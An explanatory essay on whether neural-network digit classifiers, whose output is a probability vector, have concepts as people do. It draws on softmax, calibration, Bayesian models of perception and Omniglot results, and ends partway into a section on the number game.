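# Do neural-network classifiers have concepts as people do, if their output is a list of probabilities?

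## The question and the terms it needs

A digit classifier is a computer program that assigns a small image of a handwritten digit to one of ten labels, 0 to 9. Cash machines have used such programs to read cheques. Most of them are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the output fits a large set of examples, without anyone writing rules for telling a 7 from a 1. People sort the same digits at a glance. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the program's ability to sort digits means it has a concept of each one, as a person does, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "concept".

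Take one smudged figure: a short stroke across the top, a long slanting stem, and a blur where the two meet. A person looks at it and says "it's a 7". A classifier that receives the same image returns ten numbers, which might (after rounding) be these:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

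The last step of the program, a formula called softmax, makes the numbers sum to one, and engineers read them as probabilities. The whole list is called a probability vector. It contains 0.74 in the position for the label 7, but no statement that the figure is a 7.

Researchers commonly train and test these programs on MNIST, a public set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grey-scale square of 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 brightness values. The digits were written by two groups of Americans, Census Bureau staff and high-school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two because programs trained only on the staff's neat digits misread fewer than 1 in 100 of the staff's digits but about 1 in 10 of the students'. Each image has a label that records which digit it is, though at least four of these labels are wrong.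 During training, the procedure compares the network's ten numbers with the label and adjusts the connections slightly, so that the number for the labelled digit would be higher next time. After many passes through the training images, the network is tested on the test images, which were not used to adjust the connections.

Good networks misread roughly 25 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. People make mistakes too, and human readers got about 1.5% wrong on the collection of student digits from which half of MNIST comes. A more accurate network would therefore not settle whether classifiers have concepts as people do.

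### The argument from the output

The doubt starts from the contrast between "it's a 7" and the row of decimals. Set out in steps, it is this:

1. For any image, the classifier yields only graded numbers over labels.
2. A person who looks at the image recognises it as an instance of a concept.
3. So the classifier lacks the concept that the person has.

The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that nothing that yields only graded numbers can be applying a concept, and that premise is close to what is in dispute. The word "only" in the first step also needs care, because the network computes more than the ten numbers it returns. Its hidden layers carry out intermediate calculations between the pixels and the final numbers, and the output alone does not show whether anything in those layers counts as a concept.

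*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses a version of this doubt, that neural networks just estimate conditional densities. For a digit classifier, this means estimating how probable each label is, given the image. Freiesleben disputes a common view among machine-learning researchers that networks *must* develop abstract human concepts to perform complex tasks. He concludes only that networks can perform such tasks and *may* learn human concepts. *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short 2021 page from AI Impacts, also leaves open how far networks learn concepts that people could understand.

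Still, the person and the network differ over the smudge. The person's answer is all-or-nothing, while the network's is graded. They may also differ in whether they understand what they are sorting and in whether seeing a 7 is like anything for them. The argument from the output treats these as one difference, but one can occur without the others, and in some actual cases it does.

### Format

Format is the easiest of the three to change. With one extra instruction, to print whichever label has the largest number, the program prints "7" instead of a list of probabilities. A machine that reads cheques has to do something like this, because the bank needs a definite amount. The instruction doesn't change the network's connections or hidden layers, so it makes no difference to whether the network has a concept of a 7.

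People can also give graded answers. If someone looks at a smudged digit and says "a 7, I think, though it could be a 1", nobody would conclude that she lacks the concept of a 7. Human sorting is graded in some ways even when the spoken answer is a single word. Shea (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, describes the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on typicality, which found that people judge some members of a category to be poor examples of it, as a penguin is of a bird, and categorise them more slowly and less accurately. The same presumably applies to a badly written 7.

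A well-known reply to the argument from the output concerns only the output's format. The brain may also compute probabilities and produce a single answer only at the end. To decide whether a digit is a 7 or a 1, it might use something like Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

If that is right, the argument compares the network's ten numbers with the wrong stage of human recognition. The numbers would correspond to a stage before the person speaks, and the label that the extra instruction prints would correspond to the person saying "it's a 7". This somewhat strengthens the case that the classifier has concepts. But a brain and a network could both compute probabilities even if only one of them understood anything about digits, or only one had experiences.

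### Experience

For a person, there is usually something it is like to see the smudge as a 7. What she consciously sees is called the percept, which is distinct from the brain processing that leads up to it and the report that follows. A classifier has processing and an output, and few people suppose that it also has a percept, but it may still recognise things without one.

The case of RFS, a man with a rare degenerative brain disease, makes that step look unsafe. Schubert, Rothlein and colleagues (2020) studied him in *Lack of awareness despite complex visual processing*. According to Gizmodo, he reported that he could not see the digits 2 to 9 and saw squiggly black lines in their place. When a digit was printed in colour, he saw the colour as a background to the squiggles. The lines changed shape each time he looked away and back, so he could not learn to tell which digit was there.

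Schubert and colleagues recorded event-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to particular stimuli. In a passage that CTV News quotes, they report that stimuli whose identity RFS was completely unaware of still produced a pattern of neural processing that normally accompanies awareness. His distortion also affects the digits 2 to 9 but spares other shapes, which could hardly happen unless something in his visual system had first told those digits apart from everything else. The case of one patient with an unusual disease does not show how recognition works in healthy people, but it is enough to show that elaborate visual processing can occur without awareness of what is processed. So even if a classifier has no experiences, that alone does not settle whether it recognises digits.

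People can also have an experience without having a concept, if a concept must be a representation they can use in deliberate thought. Shea's example is speech sounds. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, with no gradual slide from one to the other, but they don't need such a representation of /r/ to hear it, and may not have one. Most people who have never heard of phonemes, the units of speech sound, still sort them all day. The format is all-or-nothing and the experience is vivid, but the hearer may have no concept of what she is sorting. Sorting, even by people, is therefore weaker evidence of a concept than it looks.

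### Numeral and number

"7" can mean a numeral or a number, and we need to separate the two before asking which concept the classifier might lack. The numeral is the written figure, a bar and a stem. The number is the quantity the figure stands for, in this case how many days there are in a week. The link between them is a convention that people have to learn. *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* describes children as associating an arbitrary visual symbol, such as the digit "5", with the "five-ness" of a collection.

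That learning takes time, and a child can have part of it without the rest. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development*, a comparison of Vietnamese- and French-speaking children, reviews earlier evidence of this. Children at first recite the number words without knowing what they mean. Many three-year-olds who could count to five failed when an experimenter asked them for five objects. An adult who heard only the counting might well wrongly conclude that they understood the number words.

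RFS shows the reverse pattern. The researchers helped him devise made-up symbols that he could see, to replace the digits 2 to 9. CTV News reports that these let him keep his job until he retired in 2014, and that he went on using them to write down phone numbers and other numerical information. He apparently still understood the numbers even though he could no longer see the numerals, since he could keep working once he had new symbols for them.

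MNIST concerns only numerals. The training includes no information that 7 comes after 6 or has anything to do with quantity, and it would go the same way if the ten labels were the names of ten colours. A digit classifier therefore has no concept of the number seven, but this gives little support to the argument from the output, because nobody gave the network any information about numbers. A fairer comparison is with a person's concept of the numeral. Even that includes a good deal, such as that some people put a bar through the stem, that a printed 7 and a scrawled 7 are the same numeral, and that somebody wrote a particular 7 and may have meant it as a 1.

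### A rule for membership, or a part of thoughts

In computer science, a concept is often just a rule that separates members of a category from everything else. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave this sense a mathematical form. His paper concerns recognition skills, such as recognising a table, that people have without being able to state the method they use. He counts a concept as learned once the learner has arrived at a program for recognising it without being given the program.

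Valiant's definition of successful learning uses probability. The learner can request typical examples of the concept, which appear with their natural frequencies, and can ask an "oracle" (a human expert, say) whether a given case is an instance. A number *h* sets how strict the standard is. The learner succeeds if, in a feasible number of steps and with probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, it produces a rule that never accepts a non-member and wrongly rejects at most a share 1/*h* of the members that occur naturally. With *h* = 100 and the concept 7, the learner would have at least a 99% chance of producing a rule that accepts no other digit and misses at most 1% of the 7s. Valiant notes that one can relax the definition to allow errors in both directions, which a digit classifier would need because it sometimes mistakes a 1 for a 7.

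The probabilities here describe how reliable the learning is, and the rule's own output can be a plain yes or no. The thin sense therefore does not depend on graded output, and a digit classifier that prints its top label is in effect applying ten membership rules at once. Research on animal behaviour uses "concept" in a similar way. Shea observes that researchers in that field who speak of concepts are often asking whether an animal's responses generalise across a category.

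Philosophers and many psychologists mean something richer by "concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) opens by calling concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". Shea defines them as mental representations that refer to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine in deliberate, conscious thought. Someone with a concept of the figure 7 in this sense can pick out 7s and also combine that concept with others in different thoughts. She can think that her sister crosses her 7s, that a careless 7 resembles a 1, or that if this mark is a 7, the house she wants is number 17 and not 11.

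Concepts in the rich sense also let people look past appearances. Shea cites the finding that when children hear about an animal that was born a skunk but later came to look and behave like a cat, they insist it is still a skunk. A rule based on looks alone would classify the animal as a cat.

Some philosophers who think a concept requires more than sorting don't believe in mental representations and instead identify a concept with an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the concept of a cat, which might consist in the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Valiant's requirement roughly matches the first ability but doesn't include the second.

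Researchers can test empirically whether neural networks have concepts in the rich sense. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, which holds that a concept such as "cat" has a non-arbitrary relation to concepts such as "ears" and "whiskers". They turned several of the theory's requirements into tests of behaviour on a simple visual task. The networks they tried passed the tests for grounded, modular and reusable concepts, but questions about causality remained open because researchers lacked good methods for analysing the networks' internal states.

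Splitting the word into "concept-1" and "concept-2" may not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar proposal for the dispute over whether concepts are representations, abilities or abstract objects. It replies that the different sides disagree about how to study the mind, and that new labels would hide those disagreements without removing them. For digits, though, the choice of sense changes what the argument from the output would have to show. In the thin sense, graded numbers are no obstacle, because picking the largest turns them into a rule for membership. In the rich sense, the classifier may well lack the concept, but the reason would have to be what it cannot do with a 7 after sorting it, and a system that printed only "7" could have the same shortcoming.

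## How a classifier turns an image of a digit into probabilities

The classifier uses the same calculation to turn every image into ten numbers. Most of the calculation is multiplication and addition, and only the last step converts the results to probabilities.

### From pixels to scores

The image enters the network as 784 brightness values. *Bayesian models and neural networks*, by Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, describes the simplest kind of network, in which each unit in the first layer multiplies each value by a separate weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on through the hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer of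 weighted sums.

Networks that classify images often begin with small filters instead. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, trained such a network on MNIST. Its first layer has 16 filters and its second has 32, and each filter computes weighted sums over 3-by-3 patches of the layer's input. A hidden layer of 128 units follows, then a final layer of ten units, one for each label. The network has 206,922 adjustable numbers, took about five minutes to train on a desktop workstation, and classifies close to 99% of MNIST digits correctly.

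The totals in the final layer are called scores, or logits. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and the ten scores need not add up to a fixed total. Suppose a smudged 7 produces a score of 4 for the label 7, a score of 3 for 1, a score of 1 for 9, and scores far below zero for the other seven labels.

### Softmax

Softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

probability of label k = exp(score of k) ÷ [exp(score of 0) + exp(score of 1) + … + exp(score of 9)]

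Here exp(s) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. It is positive even when s is negative. For the smudged 7 the calculation is this:

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.035 |
| The other seven together | far below zero | about 0 | about 0 |
| Total | | 77.40 | 1 |

Because the exponential grows so fast, small changes in the scores can change the probabilities a lot. If the score for 7 rose from 4 to 6, the probability of 7 would rise from 0.705 to about 0.95.

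The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A label that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as probable, however high or low the two scores are. Lowering every score by 7, so that 4, 3 and 1 become −3, −4 and −6, would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which becomes a problem when the image isn't a digit.

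### Why training aims at probabilities

The case for reading 0.705 as a probability comes from how engineers train the network. The formula alone does not make it a probability, since one can divide any ten positive numbers by their total.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, where the loss measures how bad each output is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. For a single image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss for our smudge is about 0.35 if the dataset labels it a 7, 1.35 if the label is 1, and 3.35 if the label is 9.

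For ambiguous images, this leads to outputs between 0 and 1, even though each label in the dataset is all-or-nothing. For example, if 100 smudges look exactly alike, the network has to give them all the same output, even if 70 are labelled 7 and 30 are labelled 1. If it gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 1, the average loss is about 0.76. An even split gives 0.69, and 0.7 for the 7 and 0.3 for the 1 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. Giving the 7 a probability of 1 would make the loss infinite on the 30 labelled 1.

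Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved the general result for networks whose outputs are separate numbers between 0 and 1. Xie (2024), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, gives a version for softmax. Let P(k) be the true probability of label k given the image, and let q(k) be the network's number for it. The average loss on such images is −Σ P(k) log q(k), where Σ means a sum over the ten labels. The amount by which this exceeds the loss of a network that returns P itself is

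loss(q) − loss(P) = −Σ P(k) log[q(k) ÷ P(k)]

The logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, and equals it only when t is 1. Putting t = q(k) ÷ P(k) gives

loss(q) − loss(P) ≥ −Σ P(k) [q(k) ÷ P(k) − 1] = −[Σ q(k) − Σ P(k)] = −(1 − 1) = 0

So no output has a lower average loss than the true probabilities, and any other output has a higher one.

In Bayesian terms, P(k) is a posterior, the probability of label k given the image. A program could also compute it by modelling how people write each digit and then applying Bayes' rule, but the network is a discriminative model, which computes the probabilities directly from the image.

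The posterior still depends on the prior, which is how common each digit is. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of each digit. Richard and Lippmann explain that a trained network can be adjusted for a different mix by dividing each output by that label's share of the training data, multiplying by its share in actual use, and rescaling the results to sum to one. If 1s were three times as common as 7s and 9s on some set of forms, the probabilities for our smudge would change from 0.705 for 7, 0.26 for 1 and 0.035 for 9 to about 0.46, 0.51 and 0.02. The best guess would then be 1 instead of 7, even though the image and the network were the same.

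### When the result holds

The proof identifies the best possible output, but a real network may not reach it. The network needs enough training data and enough units to represent the true probabilities, and training has to find weights close to the best ones. The images it later receives must also come from the same kinds of writers, pens and scanners as the training images, in the same proportions.

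Richard and Lippmann tested some of these conditions on artificial problems with a single input number, whose true probabilities they knew. A network with 24 hidden units, trained on 4,000 examples of each class, gave estimates close to the true probabilities. The estimates got worse when they cut the examples to 1,000 or the hidden units to four. The estimates were worst for inputs that rarely occurred in any class.

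Xie found something similar with two overlapping bell curves, one twice as wide as the other. Far enough to the right, the wider curve becomes the more probable source again, because the narrow one falls faster. Very few training examples came from that region, and after 10,000 rounds of updates the network's output there was still far from correct. This is harder with images, because they have 784 input numbers and almost all possible combinations look nothing like a digit.

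### Calibration

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real smudges, so researchers use a weaker test: whether the network's confidence, meaning the largest number in each vector, matches how often the network is right. If a classifier is calibrated, then among all the images where its largest number is 0.7, about 70% of its top labels are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten such predictions. The classifier would count as calibrated at that level if seven were right, but not if four were.

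Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, they sort test images into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of images in its bin. Suppose one bin holds 900 of 1,000 test images, with an average confidence of 0.99, and the network classifies 98% of them correctly. The other bin holds the remaining 100, with an average confidence of 0.7, and the network classifies half of them correctly. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.029, and most of it comes from the smaller bin.

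A network can be well calibrated without having found the posterior. A program that ignored the image and returned 0.1 for every label would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of digits, but its output wouldn't help identify any of them. ECE also uses only the highest probability for each image, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) points out, whereas perfect calibration concerns every probability in the vector. For our smudge, ECE would use the 0.705 and leave out the 0.26.

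The best-known measurements are in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). They compared LeNet, a small five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on photographs of 100 kinds of object. LeNet's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate but overconfident, with confidence substantially higher than its accuracy.

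Guo and colleagues suggest a reason, though they don't claim to have shown the cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by moving the probabilities it gives their correct labels closer to 1. On new images, such high probabilities are often unjustified. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images got worse, which means the network classified more images correctly even as its probabilities became less accurate overall.

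The contrast between old and new networks is somewhat uncertain, partly because ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) reports a comparison on another set of photographs. LeNet again looked better calibrated in plots of accuracy against confidence, but the deeper networks did better on some numerical estimates of miscalibration.

Recent results are also mixed. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older and less accurate network had an ECE of 0.038. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports overconfidence in every model tested from three families that answer questions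 about medical images, and larger models were no better. Those models are general-purpose systems that handle both text and images, so they are very different from a digit classifier. Neither result shows how well calibrated a particular MNIST network is, but together they make it unsafe to assume that networks all err in the same direction.

Engineers can often correct the probabilities after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all the scores by one constant before applying softmax, and choose the constant using images kept out of training. Dividing our scores by 2 would change the vector to about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But calibration also depends on the images. When they badly corrupted the images, the same correction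 left another network worse calibrated than it was without correction.

Measured calibration also depends on what the labels record. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where people disagree about the right label and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice. One artificial example includes a group of ambiguous items that 70% of annotators would label one way and 30% another. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error measured against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against labels drawn from the 70/30 split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

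How graded a network's output is depends partly on how people labelled the data. If seven readers in ten took a smudge for a 7 and the dataset recorded only "7", the training target for smudges like it would be 1.0, and an ideal network would output 1.0. If the labels instead recorded what each writer had meant, the ideal output might be 0.7.

### What the numbers do not mean

A value of 0.7 for the digit 7 means that 70 of the 100 smudges in the imagined pile have the label 7. The rest have the label 1, and none is labeled as partly a 7, so the value doesn't mean that the figure is 70% of a seven. It also doesn't measure how good an example of a 7 the figure is. An ugly 7 with a crooked stem and a bar through it may not resemble any other digit, and a well-trained network should then give the label 7 a probability close to 1.

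Most output vectors put nearly all the probability on one digit, unlike our smudge's. Sikar and colleagues averaged the outputs for all correctly read digits of each kind and found that the distances between the ten averages ranged from 1.368 to 1.402. The largest possible distance is the square root of 2, about 1.414, which two vectors reach only if each has a 1 in a different position and zeros everywhere else. The average output for a correctly read digit must therefore have roughly 0.98 in one position. Some images are exceptions, such as a 6 in the training set that received 0.495 for 6 and 0.491 for 5. For a clean 7, however, the network returns something like 0.98 for 7, which is close to a person's answer of "it's a 7".

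The probabilities also have to sum to one whatever the image shows. If someone gives a letter A to a classifier whose only labels are the ten digits, it still divides the whole probability among those digits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network that misread 1.69% of the MNIST test digits and then gave it other images. Its largest probability averaged 0.92 for printed letters and 0.91 for random noise, compared with the 0.1 that an even split would give.

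This doesn't contradict the posterior result, which covers only images from the same distribution as the training images. The training data contained no letters, so the loss never penalised a confident answer for one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) mentions another possible cause, the function that replaces negative totals with zero. Some researchers consider such functions a core reason for high confidence far from the training data.

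Hendrycks and Gimpel's network gave an average top number of 0.86 to the digits it got wrong. This doesn't by itself prove miscalibration, since even a calibrated classifier should misread 20 of every 1,000 digits to which it gives 0.98. The results for letters and noise are stronger evidence against treating the top number as the probability that the classifier is right. The top number still gave some information about whether an image was a digit. In a random pair of one digit and one printed letter, the digit had the higher top number about 85% of the time.

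Designers can build a classifier that also rejects images outside its known categories. One method adds an extra output for "none of these" and trains it on examples from outside those categories. For digits this would be an eleventh output, trained perhaps on letters and scribbles. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with others. In its tests on photographs, this simple method was more dependable than several more elaborate ones.

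Another method keeps the original labels and rejects an image if some measure of confidence falls below a threshold. That measure can be the largest raw score instead of the largest probability. The raw score reflects the overall level of the scores, which softmax removes. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 would then count as better evidence of a digit than −3, −4 and −6, although softmax gives the same probabilities for both.

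### One label from the same network

A program that prints only the top label doesn't need softmax, because softmax always gives a higher score a higher probability. For our smudge, "7" has the highest score (4, compared with 3 and 1), so the program can print "7" without computing any probabilities.

If the numbers are close to the true posterior, printing the top label is the best way to minimize mistakes, because the most probable label is most often right. Its probability doesn't have to be above 0.5. Richard and Lippmann discuss a different policy for reading the amounts on cheques, where a wrong amount may cost more than a clerk's time. If every number is below a threshold, the program rejects the image and a clerk reads it. With a threshold of 0.9, a clerk would read our smudge.

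A bank that recorded only the top label would lose information, because a 6 that received 0.495, against 0.491 for the next most likely digit, would look the same in its records as a clear 6. But the designer chooses whether the program reads out the final layer as ten probabilities, a single digit or a request for help.

The graded numbers themselves are harder to remove, because training depends on them. A slight change to one weight usually leaves the printed label the same, so a procedure that used only printed labels could rarely determine which way to adjust the weight. The scores and the loss do change slightly, and the procedure uses those changes to choose the direction.

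So the first step of the argument from the output, that a classifier yields only graded numbers, is false as worded. The argument could instead use a weaker claim, that the classifier computes graded scores before any label appears, which is true whichever readout the designer chooses. But this distinguishes classifiers from people only if nothing graded comes before a person's judgment "it's a 7", and facts about softmax can't show that.

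## How Bayesian models describe human recognition of a digit

Bayesian models of perception are one account of what happens before a person judges "it's a 7". They treat recognition as inference about a cause. The reader has only the mark on the page and must infer which digit the writer meant. Several digits could have produced the same mark, so the reader needs a way to weigh them against each other.

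### Bayes' rule for one smudge

For each digit, Bayes' rule combines the prior, its probability before anyone looks at the mark, with the likelihood, which is how probable a mark exactly like this one is if the writer did write that digit. As Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, states the rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

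P(digit | image) ∝ P(image | digit) × P(digit)

Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all ten digits gives probabilities that sum to one.

In the example of the smudged 7, if all ten digits are equally common, each has a prior of 0.1. The likelihoods would be tiny, because any exact arrangement of 784 pixels is very improbable, but only their ratios matter. Someone writing a 7 might be 20.1 times as likely to produce this smudge as someone writing a 9, and someone writing a 1 might be 7.4 times as likely to produce it as someone writing a 9. People writing the other seven digits would almost never produce it.

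| Digit | Prior | Likelihood, relative to 9 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 2.01 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.260 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Total | | | 2.85 | 1 |

This is the same vector that softmax gave for scores of 4, 3 and 1. The match comes from the choice of likelihoods, since 20.1 is e³, 7.4 is e², and the scores for 7 and 1 exceed the score for 9 by 3 and 2. If a network's outputs equal the true posterior and the priors are equal, the difference between its scores for two digits is the logarithm of the ratio of those digits' likelihoods.

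### What context changes

Context can change the prior while the mark stays the same. Suppose the smudge is the first digit of a house number on a short street, where a first digit of 1 is three times as probable as either 7 or 9. The products of prior and likelihood for 7, 1 and 9 are then in the ratio 20.1 to 22.2 to 1. The posteriors are about 0.46 for 7, 0.51 for 1 and 0.02 for 9, the same as when the network's outputs were reweighted for forms with extra 1s. The best answer is now 1, because its prior is more than about 2.7 times the prior for 7, which is enough to outweigh the higher likelihood of the mark under 7.

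A classifier can make this adjustment too, by adding the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, to the score for 1. That raises the score from 3 to 4.1, just above the score of 4 for the label 7. A person reading an envelope can look at the rest of the address, but an image of a single digit contains no information about the street. To supply the factor of 3, the designer would need a second program that estimates how common each digit is in that position, or a network that also receives the surroundings as input and has trained on examples of them.

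Knowledge about the writer is harder to add, because it changes the likelihoods. Suppose people in general put a bar through half their 7s, this writer puts one through nine in ten of hers, and the smudge clearly has no bar. Her 7s are only a fifth as likely to lack a bar as an average writer's. The 20.1 for 7 therefore falls to about 4, and the posteriors become 0.32 for 7, 0.60 for 1 and 0.08 for 9.

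No fixed adjustment to the score for 7 would work for all of this writer's digits, because a figure *with* a bar is more likely than average to be one of her 7s. The program would have to detect whether each figure has a bar. The ten output numbers don't record that, though the hidden layers might. A model of how people write 7s could include the bar explicitly, along with how often each writer adds it.

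### Recognition from a model of pen strokes

The best-known model of this kind for handwriting is Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) introduced in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. This generative model represents the concept of a character as a short program for drawing it. Several steps of the program are random, so each run produces a slightly different drawing.

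To make up a new character, BPL first picks a number of strokes. A stroke lasts from when the pen touches the paper until it lifts. BPL builds each stroke from a library of simple movements, and the probability of each movement depends on the one before it. It then chooses where each stroke begins, either independently of the other strokes or at the start, at the end or partway along an earlier one. A 7 with a bar would be two strokes. The first is a movement to the right followed by a long one down and to the left, and the second is a short movement across the first stroke.

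To produce one particular drawing of the character, BPL adds small errors to the movements, shifts and rescales the whole figure, and calculates which pixels the ink would darken. For a single image, the probabilities multiply:

P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing)

The first factor is the prior. The other two, summed over all the drawings that could have led to the image, give the likelihood.

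To recognize a character, BPL works backward from the image to the strokes that could have produced it. There are too many possible programs to check them all, so BPL uses a fast search to find candidate sets of strokes and keeps a few of the best. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it adjusts those strokes to fit the second image and computes how probable that image is, given the first. This probability is high if one set of strokes can account for both images with no more variation than is normal in handwriting.

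BPL gets its probabilities from recordings of people drawing characters from 30 alphabets. The recordings show how many strokes characters tend to have, which movements tend to follow which, and how much people vary when they redraw a character. BPL therefore already has information about characters in general when it is given one from another alphabet.

### The one-example test

Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, whereas MNIST has roughly 7,000 images of each digit. The main test is to match a single image of an unfamiliar character to the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

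Two later papers add results for the same test. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviews three years of work by other groups. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) presents a hybrid model that keeps BPL's division into strokes but uses neural networks to learn which strokes are probable.

| Reader | Preparation | Errors |
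|---|---|---|
| People (40 participants) | Ordinary experience | 4.5% |
| BPL | Images and pen strokes from 30 alphabets | 3.3% |
| Feinman and Lake's hybrid | Pen strokes from 30 alphabets | 5.7% |
| Standard image-classifying network | Images from 30 alphabets | 13.5% |
| Siamese network, which compares pairs of images | The same, plus altered copies | 8.0% |
| Prototypical network, trained on many one-example tests | Images from 30 alphabets | 13.7% |
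| Attentive recurrent comparator, which compares two images part by part | Four times as many characters, plus distorted copies | 1.5% |

The human error rate is probably too high, since the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. BPL's low error rate depends on more than Bayes' rule. A version that could use only one stroke for each character had an error rate of 14.0%, and one that hadn't learned from the other alphabets how drawings of a character vary had an error rate of 11.0%.

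The attentive recurrent comparator beat both BPL and people, so a low error rate on this test does not show that a person or model uses strokes. The comparator trained on extra characters, made by rotating existing ones by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and treating them as new. Lake and colleagues object that people don't get this much preparation, since most learn to read only one or a few alphabets. With only five alphabets to train on, BPL still made only about 4% errors, while the prototypical network made about 30%. But BPL also had two advantages over the networks that trained on images, because its designers built strokes into the model and trained it on recordings of pen movements.

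Classifying is also just one of five tasks in the Omniglot challenge, which include dividing a character into strokes, drawing new examples of it and inventing new characters. In one test, judges saw drawings of a new character by nine people beside nine by BPL and tried to pick out the machine's set. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they watched films of the characters being drawn, they were right 59% of the time, so the order and direction of BPL's strokes were somewhat less convincing than its finished drawings.

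The 2019 review found that no neural network had attempted all five tasks. Feinman and Lake later did four of them with a single hybrid model, although they judged some of the results only by eye. Other networks have improved at drawing. In *Latent Representation Matters*, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on 550 categories of sketches with 500 examples each. Given one sketch from a new category, the best models drew variations that were almost as recognisable and original as people's. The paper describes the gap between people and machines on this task as "almost closed".

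Lake and colleagues argue that human-like learning also needs prior knowledge of the domain, but researchers disagree about how much. The model in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) has no background training. The paper reports strong results in generating characters and "good (albeit not excellent)" results in classifying them.

None of these results shows directly that people recognise characters by working out pen strokes. Lake and colleagues think people partly do this, and cite earlier behavioural studies as well as their own results. Some recent support comes from *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026), which tested whether people and models that handle both video and text could identify handwriting from the movements that produce it. It reports low scores for the models in every style of writing, and suggests that people use intuitive models of how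 a hand moves. However, reading a moving hand may depend more on knowledge of movement than reading a finished 7 does. Lake and colleagues also propose testing infants, who can sort things by sight before they can draw. If infants who have never drawn recognised new characters as adults do, knowledge of pen strokes would at least not have to come from using a pen.

### How far a concept extends

When a person reads a 7, the hypotheses are the ten digits she already knows. People also have to work out what a new concept covers, which Bayesian models describe with a different set of hypotheses. The standard illustration is the number game, which Tenenbaum, one of BPL's makers, published in 2000. *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9* (Lucas, 2022) explains the game and the model.

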